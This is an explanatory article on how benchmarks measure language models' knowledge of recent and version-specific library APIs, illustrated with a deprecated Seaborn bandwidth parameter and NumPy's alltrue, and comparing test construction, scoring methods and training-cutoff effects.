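# Benchmarking language models on knowledge of recent software APIs

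## What is being tested when a model must use a recent API?

In a test of recent API knowledge, a language model must write a program that uses software whose interface has changed, often after the model's developer finished collecting training data. Researchers build these tests to find out how models handle software that keeps changing, and software vendors build them to see whether coding assistants can use their current products. The scores are also relevant to how far current systems are from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

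Most programs use libraries, which are code that other people have packaged for reuse. To use a library, a programmer needs to know its API (application programming interface), meaning the functions, parameters and rules through which a program uses it. A company that sells a product or a cloud service usually ships an SDK (software development kit), a package of libraries and tools for using the product from code. Libraries and SDKs are released in numbered versions, and a project normally fixes, or "pins", the versions it depends on so that new releases do not change its behaviour unexpectedly.

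A new version may only add to the API, or it may contain a breaking change, which makes code written for the earlier version fail or behave differently. Maintainers often deprecate an API before making such a change. They advise against using it, usually name a replacement, and warn that they may remove it later. The deprecated API usually keeps working in the meantime.

A model learns about APIs from its training data, which contains nothing after a date called the training cutoff. The developer may state this date, or outsiders may infer it by testing. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without consulting any text. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know library versions, includes a minimal test of this knowledge. The model gets only a function's full name and a version number, with no surrounding code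 or documentation, and must reproduce the function's whole signature, including argument names, defaults and order.

### One plotting call in Seaborn 0.13.0

Seaborn is a Python library for statistical graphics. Its `violinplot` function draws the distribution of each group of numbers as a smooth outline. It computes the outline by placing a small bell curve on every observation and adding the curves up. The width of these curves is called the bandwidth, and a larger bandwidth gives a smoother outline.

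Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, a set of Python problems tied to stated library versions, asked for a function that plots two columns of a table and "scales the bandwidth to 1.5", using Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced this call:

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The benchmark's check rejected it, with the message that `bw` should not be used and that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` should. A call that fits the stated version is:

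```python
sns.violinplot(data=data, x='x', y='y', bw_adjust=1.5)
```

Seaborn 0.13.0 deprecated `bw` in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, according to the release notes *v0.13.0 (September 2023)*. The two new parameters use a number differently. Seaborn's current documentation says that `bw_method` takes either the name of a standard rule or a number, which the function multiplies by the standard deviation of the data in each group. `bw_adjust` then scales the result. The default rule, Scott's, gives a factor of n^(−1/5) for a group of n observations, or about 0.40 for a group of 100. With `bw_adjust=1.5`, the bells in such a group are therefore about 0.60 standard deviations wide. With the old `bw=1.5`, they are 1.5 standard deviations wide, or two and a half times as wide. The instruction reads more naturally as a request for `bw_adjust=1.5`, though somebody who took 1.5 to be the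 factor itself could write `bw_method=1.5`, which is also current in 0.13.0.

A programmer who has used Seaborn for years and remembers it exactly as it stood in the summer of 2023 would, without documentation open, write the same call as GPT-4o-mini. The manual for the previous version shows `bw=.15` as the way to get a narrower bandwidth, and an older edition shows `bw=.2`. She may also remember that `kdeplot`, the function for plain density curves, deprecated `bw` in version 0.11.0 in favor of the same two replacements. The release notes, *v0.11.0 (September 2020)*, call the overhaul of `kdeplot` "a necessarily API-breaking change". But `violinplot` kept the old parameter for another three years. The rest of its signature changed too, from 21 named parameters in the previous version's documentation to 34 in the current one, three of them deprecated.

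Running the code might not show her the mistake either. Gemfury's *seaborn / categorical.py*, a package host's copy of the plotting code from after the change, still accepts `bw`. It passes the value to `bw_method`, issues a warning that `bw` will become an error in version 0.15.0, and draws the plot. So `bw` is deprecated but not yet removed, and GPT-4o-mini failed because the benchmark checks the parameter, even though the call would have run in Seaborn. The same release also made a real breaking change that is easier to miss. Box plots used to give each box its own colour by default, but from 0.13.0 the boxes share one, so old code runs without an error or warning and produces a different picture.

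Nobody has measured how often human programmers would mistakenly use `bw`, at least on this benchmark, and Misra and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among its limitations. A baseline would help in interpreting the error, which looks careless by the current manual but competent by the manual from a year earlier.

### Three tasks that people confuse

A model can meet the new `violinplot` in at least three ways, and they make different demands.

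A model may have to use a post-cutoff API, one that the maintainers introduced or changed after the model's training data ends. *Generative Compilation* (2026) includes a test of this kind, UpdatedAPI. It draws on the 100 most downloaded Rust packages with a new minor or major version in the previous six months, keeps those whose public API had changed, and consists of 30 small projects in which the model has to write the missing function bodies. The model did not see the correct names and rules in training, so the test measures how well it adapts to something new. Without help it can only guess. Some guesses are reasonable, and anybody who knew how `kdeplot` had changed might have predicted that `violinplot` would follow. But parameter names are conventions that somebody chose, so programming skill is not enough to derive them, and `bw_adjust` could just as well have been called `bw_scale`.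 If the test supplies the new documentation, it instead measures whether the model can read about an unfamiliar interface and use it correctly, perhaps against habit.

In version-conditioned generation, the model has to write code for a stated version of a library, which it may have seen in training. Its weights probably contain the necessary facts along with facts about earlier and later versions, and it has to use the version number in the prompt to choose among them. Misra and colleagues deliberately chose library versions that fall within the training window of most of the models they tested, and they describe the difficulty as one of "control and disambiguation". Knowledge of newer versions can lead a model to the wrong answer. In an example on their project page, the task is to compute the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability with version 1.9.0 of PyTorch, a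 machine-learning library. PyTorch's function for this, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, is only available from version 1.11, so a model that uses it fails. The correct answer for 1.9.0 uses a function from another library, SciPy.

There is still some demand for old versions. According to the download counter pepy.tech, version 0.13.2 of *seaborn* made up 88.2% of downloads in a recent quarter, while version 0.12.2, which predates the bandwidth change, made up 3.8%, or 3.4 million downloads. These counts include automated build systems, so they overstate the number of people involved, but somebody maintains the projects that those systems build. For a project on 0.12.2, using `bw_adjust` instead of the documented parameter `bw` is a mistake.

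Some problems name a version but don't depend on it. To filter these out of VersionExec, a test in which code must run under a target version, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) had GPT-5.4 solve each candidate problem without added context. It then ran the solutions in both the old and the new environment and discarded every problem whose solution passed in both. The Seaborn problem would survive that filter only if its tests checked for the parameter by name, since the call with `bw` runs before and after the change.

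Migration, the remaining task, means moving existing code from one version to another. The working code shows the model the old names and what the program is supposed to do, and the model has to preserve that behaviour. For example, `bw=.15` in the old code should become `bw_method=.15`. A model that knows the new signature perfectly could still write `bw_adjust=.15` instead. That code would run, and it would pass a check that only looked for the old parameter's removal, but the violin would be far more jagged than the original.

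Part of the confusion comes from the literature's labels. Misra and colleagues contrast their benchmark with "code evolution", a term they use for both migration and the use of versions the model has never seen. The two often coincide because people usually upgrade to something recent, but migration can also be between versions the model has seen. The same paper lists one such case as future work, in which a model trained on PyTorch 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 receives a solution in 1.8 and has to upgrade it to 1.9 or downgrade it to 1.7.

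Whether a problem involves an unseen API also depends on which model is being tested. The *seaborn* page on piwheels, a Python package index, dates the release of 0.13.0 to 29 September 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. GPT-4o mini could therefore have seen the new version in training, but two days leave time for the release notes and very little code that uses the new parameters, compared with years of code that uses `bw`. The same problem would clearly test adaptation for a model with a 2022 cutoff and the ability to keep versions apart for a model trained in 2026. As newer models are evaluated, a fixed benchmark will shift from testing adaptation to testing whether models can keep versions apart.

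### Closed-book and open-book tests

A closed-book test gives the model no documentation, no search and no way to run code. In the version Misra and colleagues describe on the project page, the model receives the problem statement and the starting code, and completes the function in a single pass. The output depends on parametric knowledge and whatever the model can infer from the prompt. An open-book test provides at least one of the missing aids, and because these aids are quite different, "open-book" covers a wide range of conditions.

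The most direct way to give a model information about a recent API is to put the documentation in the prompt. If the prompt includes seaborn's 0.13.0 page for `violinplot`, the model can read that `bw` is deprecated and what has replaced it, but somebody has to find that page first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software selects relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, so a failure may lie with the retrieval rather than the model. With web search, the model itself has to decide that it needs to look something up. It then has to notice which version a page describes, because seaborn's old manuals are still online and recommend `bw`.

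Running the code provides a different kind of evidence. If a function does not exist in the installed version, the program crashes and the error message shows where. Execution helps less in the Seaborn case, where the plot still appears and the only sign of trouble is the warning. Python sends warnings to the error stream, so a tool that returns only the program's normal output would hide it. Showing the model the message from the benchmark's own check would help far more, because that message names both new parameters.

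A coding agent is a model running in a loop with such tools. It can open files, run terminal commands, perhaps search the web, and try again after seeing the result. This is closer to how programmers work, since few of them see any value in writing plotting code from memory. A closed-book score by itself is therefore little evidence of whether an agent would finish a task, though it is some evidence of how often the agent will start from a wrong belief. If code based on a wrong belief still produces a working plot, the agent has no obvious reason to check that belief.

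A failed test therefore has several possible explanations. GPT-4o-mini may never have learned the new parameter names. It may have learned them, but "0.13.0" in the prompt was too weak a cue to outweigh all the older code. Or it may have misinterpreted the instruction "scales the bandwidth to 1.5", an ordinary comprehension error that a list of parameters might not fix. Giving the same model the right documentation and repeating the problem would narrow down the cause. If it then passes, it could use the API once it had the facts; if it still fails, the trouble lies in reading or programming. This doesn't fully separate missing information from missing skill, because an agent that could have searched but didn't lacked information through its own poor judgement, and recognising that one's memory may be out of date is part of a programmer's skill. Interpreting any score requires evidence of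 how much each of the two contributed to the failures.

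## How are the tests built and scored?

GPT-4o-mini's Seaborn call counts as a failure because someone found the change to `bw`, wrote a problem around it and added a check for the old parameter. A mistake at any of these steps affects the score. A simpler change in NumPy, Python's basic library for numerical arrays, illustrates the whole procedure. The changelog for NumPy 1.25.0 lists `np.alltrue` as deprecated, with `np.all` as its replacement. Both functions check whether every element of an array is true. *GitChameleon* (Islah, Gehring and colleagues, 2024), the 116-problem predecessor of the benchmark with the Seaborn problem, turns this entry into a task.

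### Finding changes and checking them

Islah and colleagues read the changelogs of popular Python libraries by hand, looking for deprecated functions, changed arguments, altered behaviour and new functions. They divided the libraries among themselves and included only those that had detailed changelogs and that at least one of them knew. This method takes a lot of expert time and favours libraries whose maintainers write careful notes.

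A model can read the notes faster. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, had GPT-5 mini go through the release notes of popular Python libraries, list the API changes and sort them into deprecations, modifications and additions. Models make mistakes at this, so two of the researchers checked every entry and removed those that were misclassified or weren't real changes, which left 270. This kind of check doesn't recover changes that the model overlooked or that the maintainers left out of the notes.

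The alternative is to compare the software itself, or its documentation, from one version to the next. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large and mostly Python benchmark, compared the source code of consecutive library versions to find API names that had appeared or disappeared. This method catches renamed functions but misses changes to functions that keep their names, such as the change to `violinplot`'s bandwidth parameters.

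Documentation lists parameters too, but it can be years behind. *LibEvoBench* gives the example of `torch.Size`, which has been in PyTorch since its earliest releases but only entered the official documentation with version 2.4, in July 2024. A pipeline that relied on the documentation would class it as new, which might make models seem to know post-cutoff APIs better than they do. LibEvoBench therefore counts an API as present in a version only if the documentation's index lists it and a program can find it in the installed package. It leaves 3.4% of entries undecided because the two sources conflict.

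Changes in behaviour are harder to find, since the signature stays the same. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for them by combining changelogs with comparisons of documentation and source code. Behavioural changes make up a third of the 588 changes in *RustEvo²*, their benchmark for the programming language Rust.

CodeUpdateArena avoids the search. According to Islah and colleagues, its API changes are synthetic, and a language model generated its 670 problems. No model can have learned these changes from a real library's release, but they are also less realistic. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), a paper on correcting deprecated API use by editing a model's weights, objects to update tasks of this sort, citing one that gives `numpy.argsort` a `reverse` parameter. The real function has no such parameter, so a model could fail the task even if its knowledge of NumPy is correct.

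### Writing a task that needs the change

The NumPy task asks for "a function that checks if all elements in an array are true". The starter code calls this function `alltrue_fn`, which hints at the deprecated name. Hints like this are easy to leave in a prompt and can raise or lower a score.

Test builders also have to decide whether to name the API in the prompt. Ashik and colleagues describe the update in the prompt and ask for an example that uses it, so it is clear what the model should do. Liang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3 to write tasks that need the API without mentioning it, and a second model to check that the name did not appear. Leaving out the name is closer to ordinary programming, but it allows solutions that avoid the new API.

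In one example from Liang and colleagues' paper, a task called for `first_chunk_mut`, a method stabilised in Rust 1.77.0 that returns the first N elements of a slice as a fixed-size array. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead used the older approach of checking the length by hand and casting a pointer in a block marked "unsafe". The code works, but Liang and colleagues count it as a failure because the new method is safer and shorter. That is reasonable for a test of current practice, though it would be wrong for a test of whether models can write working programs.

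A change can also be newer than the training cutoff without requiring any new knowledge. One of the updates that Ashik and colleagues collected removes `scipy.histogram` from SciPy's main namespace in favor of `numpy.histogram`, which is much older than the update. A model that always wrote `numpy.histogram` would pass without knowing about the update. They report that 27 of their 45 deprecation cases involve APIs from before December 2023, and they think this partly explains why deprecations were easier than modifications.

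Filtering helps, but VersionExec's filter still keeps a problem if GPT-5.4's solution fails in both environments, and such a failure may have nothing to do with versions. The filter also depends on which solution one model happened to write.

Another risk is that tasks written by a model suit other models. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier for language models than real programming problems are. DeepSeek-v3, which wrote the tasks, is also one of the ten models they tested.

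### Fixing the version and testing the answer

The answer has to run against the version specified in the task. Islah and colleagues installed each version in its own virtual environment, an isolated Python installation, and ran the reference answer there to make sure it passed. Ashik and colleagues did the same with the exact release that introduced each change, and installed only that release and its dependencies. Without this isolation, another package could bring in a different version, and the test would run against the wrong API.

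Old library versions often fail to install or need other packages that have since changed. Of the 684 test programs that DeepSeek-v3 wrote for RustEvo², 96 failed to compile or run, and Liang and colleagues discarded them. Discarding them is sensible, but the remaining tasks probably over-represent software that is easy to install.

Finally, somebody has to write a check that tells the new usage from the old. Here are three answers to the NumPy task, followed by the test that Islah and colleagues printed with it:

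```python
import numpy as np

# Reference answer for NumPy 1.25.0
def alltrue_fn(arr):
    return np.all(arr)

# Valid alternative: exact match with the reference rejects it
def alltrue_fn(arr):
    return arr.all()

# Deprecated call: the test below accepts it
def alltrue_fn(arr):
    return np.alltrue(arr)

# The test
arr = np.array([1, 1, 1, 1])
assert alltrue_fn(arr) == np.all(arr)
```

The third answer passes a test meant to detect `np.alltrue` because NumPy 1.25.0 still runs the deprecated function and only issues a warning. `np.any(arr)`, which checks whether at least one element is true, would also pass because the only test array consists of ones. Adding an array containing both ones and zeros would catch `np.any` but not `np.alltrue`. To reject the deprecated call, the test has to search the code for its name, much as the Seaborn check does, or have Python treat deprecation warnings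 as errors.

VersiCode tests one task more carefully, but its tests can still misjudge a program. The task is to create two tensors (numerical arrays), pass them to a function called `release_memory`, and return them. Three of the four tests check the type and size of the result, so a program that never calls `release_memory` would pass them. The other test replaces `release_memory` with a dummy and checks that the program calls it once. It catches a missing call, but it accepts any arguments and would reject a correct program that called the function through its full module path.

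### Scoring methods and their errors

The strictest way to score an answer is exact match, which requires the same text as the reference. It takes little compute, needs no installed software and works well when the model has to fill in a single name. The longer the answer, the more often it rejects valid code, as it did with `arr.all()`.

An API hit rate is a more lenient score: the share of answers that call the required API, whether or not the call is correct. GPT-4o-mini's Seaborn answer would count as a hit if the required API were `violinplot` but a miss if it were `bw_adjust`, so the result depends on which API the benchmark's builders list as required. Wu and colleagues run a similar check on longer answers by searching the code for the API's name, and they call it "exact match". GPT-4o's functions contained the right name 59.2% of the time but passed the tests only 22.6% of the time.

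To narrow this gap without running code, they proposed the Critical Diff Check. An answer has to meet five conditions:

- It contains the required API name.
- It is valid Python.
- It calls the API with as many arguments as the reference does.
- It uses a `with` statement if the reference does.
- It uses the same keyword arguments as the reference.

On the Seaborn problem, GPT-4o-mini's call meets the first four conditions but fails the last, because it uses `bw` where the reference uses `bw_adjust`. The check correctly rejects this call, but it would also reject a correct call that passed `data` by position instead of by keyword.

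Across three models and four prompt designs, the check's average scores for whole functions correlated at 0.963 with the share of answers that passed the tests, compared with 0.897 for the name search. (The paper's text gives 0.9995, but the table lists that figure for single names.) This supports using the check to rank models, but its verdicts on individual answers can be wrong. When GPT-4o had to complete a single line, 51.8% of its answers passed the tests and 41.0% passed the check, so at least a tenth of all answers must have passed the tests but failed the check. For whole functions, more of its answers passed the check (31.7%) than the tests (22.6%).

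Execution-based scoring runs the model's answer against hidden tests. It accepts any working solution, so it is the fairest method if the tests are good. `np.alltrue` is an example of what happens when they aren't. Liang and colleagues run the tests and also check automatically that the answer contains the required API.

Ashik and colleagues count a program as executable if it runs without an error, and do not test its output. A program that defined a function but never called it would count. They also compute the executable rate only for answers that use the update in some way. If 80% of answers use the update and half of those run, the executable rate is 50%, though only 40% of all answers both use the update and run.

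The researchers use another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether an answer uses the update at all. A judge model can recognise valid alternatives that fixed rules would miss, and it can grade thousands of answers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 91.4%. An error rate of almost 9% is small next to the gap between models that score 40% and 70%, but it makes models that both score above 90% hard to compare.

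Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so many papers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose that two out of six answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 2/6, or 33%, and pass@3 is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. A pass@10 score therefore describes a user who can try ten times and recognise the right answer, which is a generous assumption when the wrong answer may also run.

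### VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval

VersiCode set the pattern for tests that state a library version. To build it, Wu and colleagues collected Python code covering 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. The code came from usage examples in the libraries' own source, programs published with research papers, and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each record has a library, a version, a code snippet and a ChatGPT-written description of what the snippet does.

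The completion tasks hide a single token (usually a function or variable name), a line or a block of code. The 76,074 migration tasks supply code for one version of a library and ask for the equivalent in another, either older or newer. Running the code for every task would have required environments for thousands of versions, so Wu and colleagues wrote executable tests for only 119 functions from 12 libraries, with help from GPT-4.

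GPT-4o, the best of 23 models, filled in the hidden name correctly 70.4% of the time. It scored 87.2% on Stack Overflow code and 58.4% on the libraries' own examples. Wu and colleagues suspect that models had seen much of the Stack Overflow code in training, in which case the higher score partly reflects memorization. Scores on the libraries' own examples were also lower for later releases over the period from 2015 to 2023. GPT-4o also had difficulty with migration, where 22.8% to 39.8% of its answers passed the Critical Diff Check, depending on whether the move was between major or minor versions.

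Including the version number in the prompt made little difference. When GPT-4o had to write a whole function, it passed the tests 22.6% of the time with the version number and 24.8% without it. Removing the import lines reduced the score to 7.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that context helps, but the import line in their printed example contains `release_memory`, the function the model has to supply, so part of the benefit may come from having the answer in the prompt.

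*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covers only eight Python libraries but follows them more closely. Its tasks include real code from GitHub, with the library version taken from each project's `requirements.txt`, which lists its dependencies. For PyTorch and the plotting library Matplotlib, it also includes tasks generated from each version's documentation with a fixed template, so that differences in coding style cannot affect the comparison. The model completes a line of code, and the score is F1, which combines the share of the model's API calls that are in the reference with the share of the reference's calls that the model produced. An answer with the right call and one wrong call gets 0.67, even if the wrong call would crash the program.

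Kuhar and colleagues label an API "deprecated" in the last version before its removal, so it is still the correct answer there. In the NumPy task, by contrast, the deprecated call is the mistake. StarCoder2, an open coding model from 2024, scored 38.6 on deprecated APIs in Matplotlib versions from 2019, compared with 61.8 on all APIs from that year. CodeGen is an older model with a 2022 cutoff. Its score on newly introduced Matplotlib APIs fell from 56.3 for 2022 to 44.1 for 2023, while its overall score barely changed. Kuhar and colleagues suggest using drops like this to estimate a model's cutoff.

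Kuhar and colleagues also compared three prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on Matplotlib with only the surrounding code, 53.1 with a comment stating the version, and 66.7 with retrieved documentation for that version. The last score is probably optimistic, because they produced the search query by showing another model the correct answer and asking it to describe the code without revealing the names. A programmer who doesn't know the answer would probably write a worse query. They also warn that the tested models may have seen some of the GitHub code in training.

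### What later tests changed

The most important change was to score models by running the code they write. Islah and colleagues criticised VersiCode for relying on string matching, and *Beyond Repository Boundaries* makes a similar objection to LibEvolutionEval. Builders also began to select API changes by whether they came before or after a model's cutoff. RustEvo² has separate subsets from before and after the cutoffs of the models compared, and Ashik and colleagues used only releases from after December 2023. Automated construction lets builders keep adding API changes newer than the latest models' cutoffs as new versions come out.

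| Test | Language | Size | Source of changes | Position relative to cutoff | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VersiCode, Wu and colleagues | Mainly Python | 28,595 completion and 76,074 migration tasks | Comparison of source code; dated code from three sources | Releases from 2015 to 2023, not sorted by cutoff | Exact match, Critical Diff Check; execution for a subset |
| LibEvolutionEval, Kuhar and colleagues | Python | About 34,700 tasks | Documentation of successive versions; GitHub code | Both sides | F1 on API calls |
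| GitChameleon, Islah and colleagues | Python | 116 problems | Changelogs, read by hand | Mostly before | Execution |
| GitChameleon 2.0, Misra and colleagues | Python | 328 problems | Extends GitChameleon | Before, for most models tested | Execution |
| CodeUpdateArena | Python | 670 problems | Invented by a model | Never released | Execution |
| RustEvo², Liang and colleagues | Rust | 588 tasks | Changelogs, documentation and source code | Both sides, with separate subsets | Execution and a check for the API |
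| 270-update study, Ashik and colleagues | Python | 270 updates | Release notes, read by a model and checked by people | After | Judge model, then whether the code runs |
| *LibEvoBench* | Python | About 125,000 tasks | Documentation indexes and installed packages | Successive versions, not sorted by cutoff | Exact match on names; overlap of parameters |

Not all the newer tests use execution. LibEvoBench returned to matching, which lets it cover thousands of APIs across 29 library versions. It can distinguish a call to an API from another version from a call to one that never existed, because it records when each API existed. A crash in a single environment would not always show that difference.

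## Why do models get recent APIs wrong, and does newer training data fix it?

Models with later training cutoffs usually do better on recent APIs. But the training data may still cover a release poorly even if it came out before the cutoff, because programmers write most of the code that uses a release in the years after it comes out. For example, Seaborn 0.13.0 was released two days before GPT-4o mini's stated cutoff.

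### Old usage outnumbers new usage

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict the text in its training data. If most `violinplot` calls in that text use `bw` to set the bandwidth, then `bw` is the most likely continuation, and a model that has learned the data well will write it. Those calls remain in public repositories, tutorials and forum answers after Seaborn's change, and the developers of later models collect them again.

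Old usage can dominate published code for years after an API changes. Suppose that programmers publish the same number of calls to a function every year, that its parameter changes when the function is eight years old, and that everybody switches on the day of the release. Two years later, the new usage makes up 2/(8 + 2), or 20%, of all published calls. It reaches half only after eight years. The wait is shorter if the amount of code published each year grows, and longer if programmers upgrade slowly. *LibEvoBench*, from Delft University of Technology and JetBrains Research, parsed about 70,000 dependency files from GitHub and found that many projects pin versions far behind the latest one, so people keep publishing examples of the old usage after a change.

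A model could in principle use a version number in the prompt to choose the right usage, but the number and the call rarely appear together in the training data. A Python project often lists its versions in a separate file, such as `requirements.txt`, while the file with the plotting code imports Seaborn without stating a version. The training data therefore contains many examples of `bw` and some of `bw_adjust`, but few that connect either to a version. This may be why stating the version made so little difference to scores on VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval, though neither study tested that explanation.

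Even when a function is entirely new, models can fall back on older ways of doing the same job. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet cast a pointer instead of using Rust's `first_chunk_mut`, Liang and colleagues attributed this to programmers' attachment to familiar idioms, which then dominate the training data. The model used the method correctly once told about it. Liang and colleagues describe the method as stable "well before" the model's cutoff, but they date its stabilization to March 2024 and the cutoff to April, which left Rust programmers very little time to rewrite their code.

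An earlier Python study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), reported that models completed code with deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38%. Its models are now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The pattern across libraries is more informative. According to Liang and colleagues, the models used deprecated APIs more often in libraries that evolve rapidly.

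Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, studied the same bias by letting models choose the version. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow that covered 267 Python libraries. In one condition, the model had to write a version number next to every library it imported. The answers clustered on a few releases. For example, 43% of the version numbers given for NumPy were 1.24.3. Overall, the chosen versions were 9 to 31 months older than the models' cutoffs.

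Models would show this lag if they favoured the version that appears most often in their training data, but there are other explanations. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and an older version may suit them. Experienced programmers also often avoid the newest release. For six of the ten models, Wang and colleagues obtained the cutoff by asking the model itself, which is unreliable.

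The lag also causes practical problems. For the condition with a version next to each import, Wang and colleagues tried to install the chosen versions under Python 3.12, then checked the code against them with a type checker, which finds calls to missing functions and calls with wrong arguments. Only 19.7% to 63.2% of tasks passed both steps, depending on the model, and most failures happened during installation.

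### Stated cutoffs and actual knowledge

A model's training data may contain very little from the months before its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested how far models' knowledge actually reaches, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The questions covered facts that nobody could reliably predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 by its agreement with a reference answer, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

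The detected cutoff dates often differ from the dates developers state, and the cutoff dates in models' own answers are even less accurate. The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
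| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | Not listed | August 2022 and January 2025 |

Pęzik and colleagues detected only one drop in the average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at a point ten months before the model's stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 declined more gradually, from 1.50 on events of December 2024 to 0.62 on those of February 2025 and 0 on those of June, two months before its stated cutoff.

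One reason for such a decline is that people have had less time to write about recent events, as with recent library versions. Another is that developers train models to decline questions about recent events. A refusal scores 0 even if the model knows the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions about events after its last detected drop, so its knowledge may extend past June 2024.

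The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 first learned from data that ended in early 2023 and then received smaller updates. But at least twelve models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023, and nine companies probably didn't all stop their main data collection in the same month. A shared source of web text or a change in the difficulty of the questions seems more plausible.

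News is also only a proxy for APIs, since a developer may collect code and news at different times. These results are still a good reason to treat a stated cutoff as an upper limit. For GPT-4o mini, the last drop is on 24 September 2023, five days before Seaborn 0.13.0 was released. The date isn't exact because there are only about seven questions per week, but it makes the model even less likely to have learned much about `bw_adjust`.

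### Before and after the cutoff in Rust

The effect of the cutoff on coding is clearest when the same models face older and newer changes. For this comparison, Liang and colleagues selected two sets of tasks from RustEvo². One has 204 tasks built on changes in Rust 1.71.0 to 1.73.0, released from July to October 2023, which they count as before the cutoffs of all five models. The other has 220 tasks from Rust 1.81.0 to 1.84.0, released from September 2024 to January 2025, after all the cutoffs. Each model attempted the tasks with and without a description of the relevant API. These are the average shares of tasks solved on the first attempt:

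| Changes | Without API information | With API information |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| After the cutoff | 32.5% | 41.4% |

Without the information, the models did 23.6 points worse on changes from after the cutoff than on earlier ones. With it, the gap widened to 29.5 points, though it should have narrowed if missing facts were the whole explanation. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about APIs they already know. The later tasks may also be harder, since the two sets contain different changes. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so the 23.6 points are probably not all due to the cutoff.

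Even with the API information in the prompt, the models handled some kinds of change better than others. Across all 588 changes and ten models, they solved 65.8% of tasks that involved newly stabilised APIs but only 38.0% of those with behavioural changes. After a behavioural change, a call that looks right may rest on an outdated assumption about what the function does. DeepSeek-v3 had the highest score on these changes, 47.7%, although it came fifth overall. Liang and colleagues think its architecture might be the reason, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-v3 wrote the tasks.

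In another experiment, giving five models API documentation through RAG raised their average score from 34.9% without information to 48.4%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also report an average of 57.7% for models that received the right information directly, and conclude that retrieval closes about 60% of the gap. The 60% figure is doubtful because the five scores behind the 57.7% are identical to the models' scores on the whole benchmark, and three of the same models solved only 41% to 46% of the post-cutoff tasks with direct information in the earlier experiment. This problem doesn't affect the measured gain from retrieval.

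All ten models did worse on 50 tasks with evolving APIs than on 50 with APIs that had stayed the same since before Rust 1.70.0. They averaged 54.6% on the evolving APIs and 72.2% on the unchanged ones, even though the prompts included the API information. Missing information therefore can't explain the 17.6-point difference. What the models had learned about older APIs may have interfered with the new information, or the functions that changed may have been harder to use in the first place.

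### The tasks and prompts in LibEvoBench

LibEvoBench also centers on comparing stable and evolving APIs, but on a much larger scale and across successive releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. An API is stable if its signature is identical in every version covered, and evolving if its signature changed or if maintainers added or removed it. The researchers tested thirteen models closed-book, and in the main experiments they also turned off extended reasoning, the text a model can produce to work through a problem before answering.

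In Signature Recall, one of three tasks, the model must give a function's full signature in a given version. In API Identification, another of the tasks, it gets a version, a module path and a description with the function's name removed, and must supply the name. For example, the answer for the path `scipy.fft` and the description "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform" is `ifht`. A programmer familiar with SciPy's abbreviations could guess this without having used the function.

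API Calling, the third task, uses real code from GitHub projects that pin a version of the library. The model fills a gap where the original has a library call. In one example, a training script prints that it is compiling the model, and the next line begins `model = torch.` and then breaks off. The original continues with `compile`. Four prompt levels add or change the information:

| Level | Information in the prompt | What the score measures |
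|---|---|---|
| L0 | The surrounding code | Name of the function |
| L1 | Code and a description with the function's name removed | Name of the function |
| L2 | Code, description and library version | Name of the function |
| L3 | Code, library version and the function's name | Share of the expected parameters |

None of the levels includes the signature, so the benchmark never tests whether a model can use complete documentation.

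The program looks up each wrong answer in its record of versions and assigns it to one of three categories. An *invalid* answer names a real function in the target version, but not the expected one. An *anachronistic* answer names a function or parameter that exists in another version but not in the target one. An *unknown* answer names something that no recorded version contains. Seaborn is not in the benchmark, but its parameters show how the categories work. For `violinplot` in version 0.12.2, `bw_adjust` would be anachronistic and an invented parameter such as `smoothness` would be unknown. In 0.13.0, the deprecated parameter `bw` would count as correct because the signature still lists it, so this method can miss deprecated parameters until the maintainers remove them.

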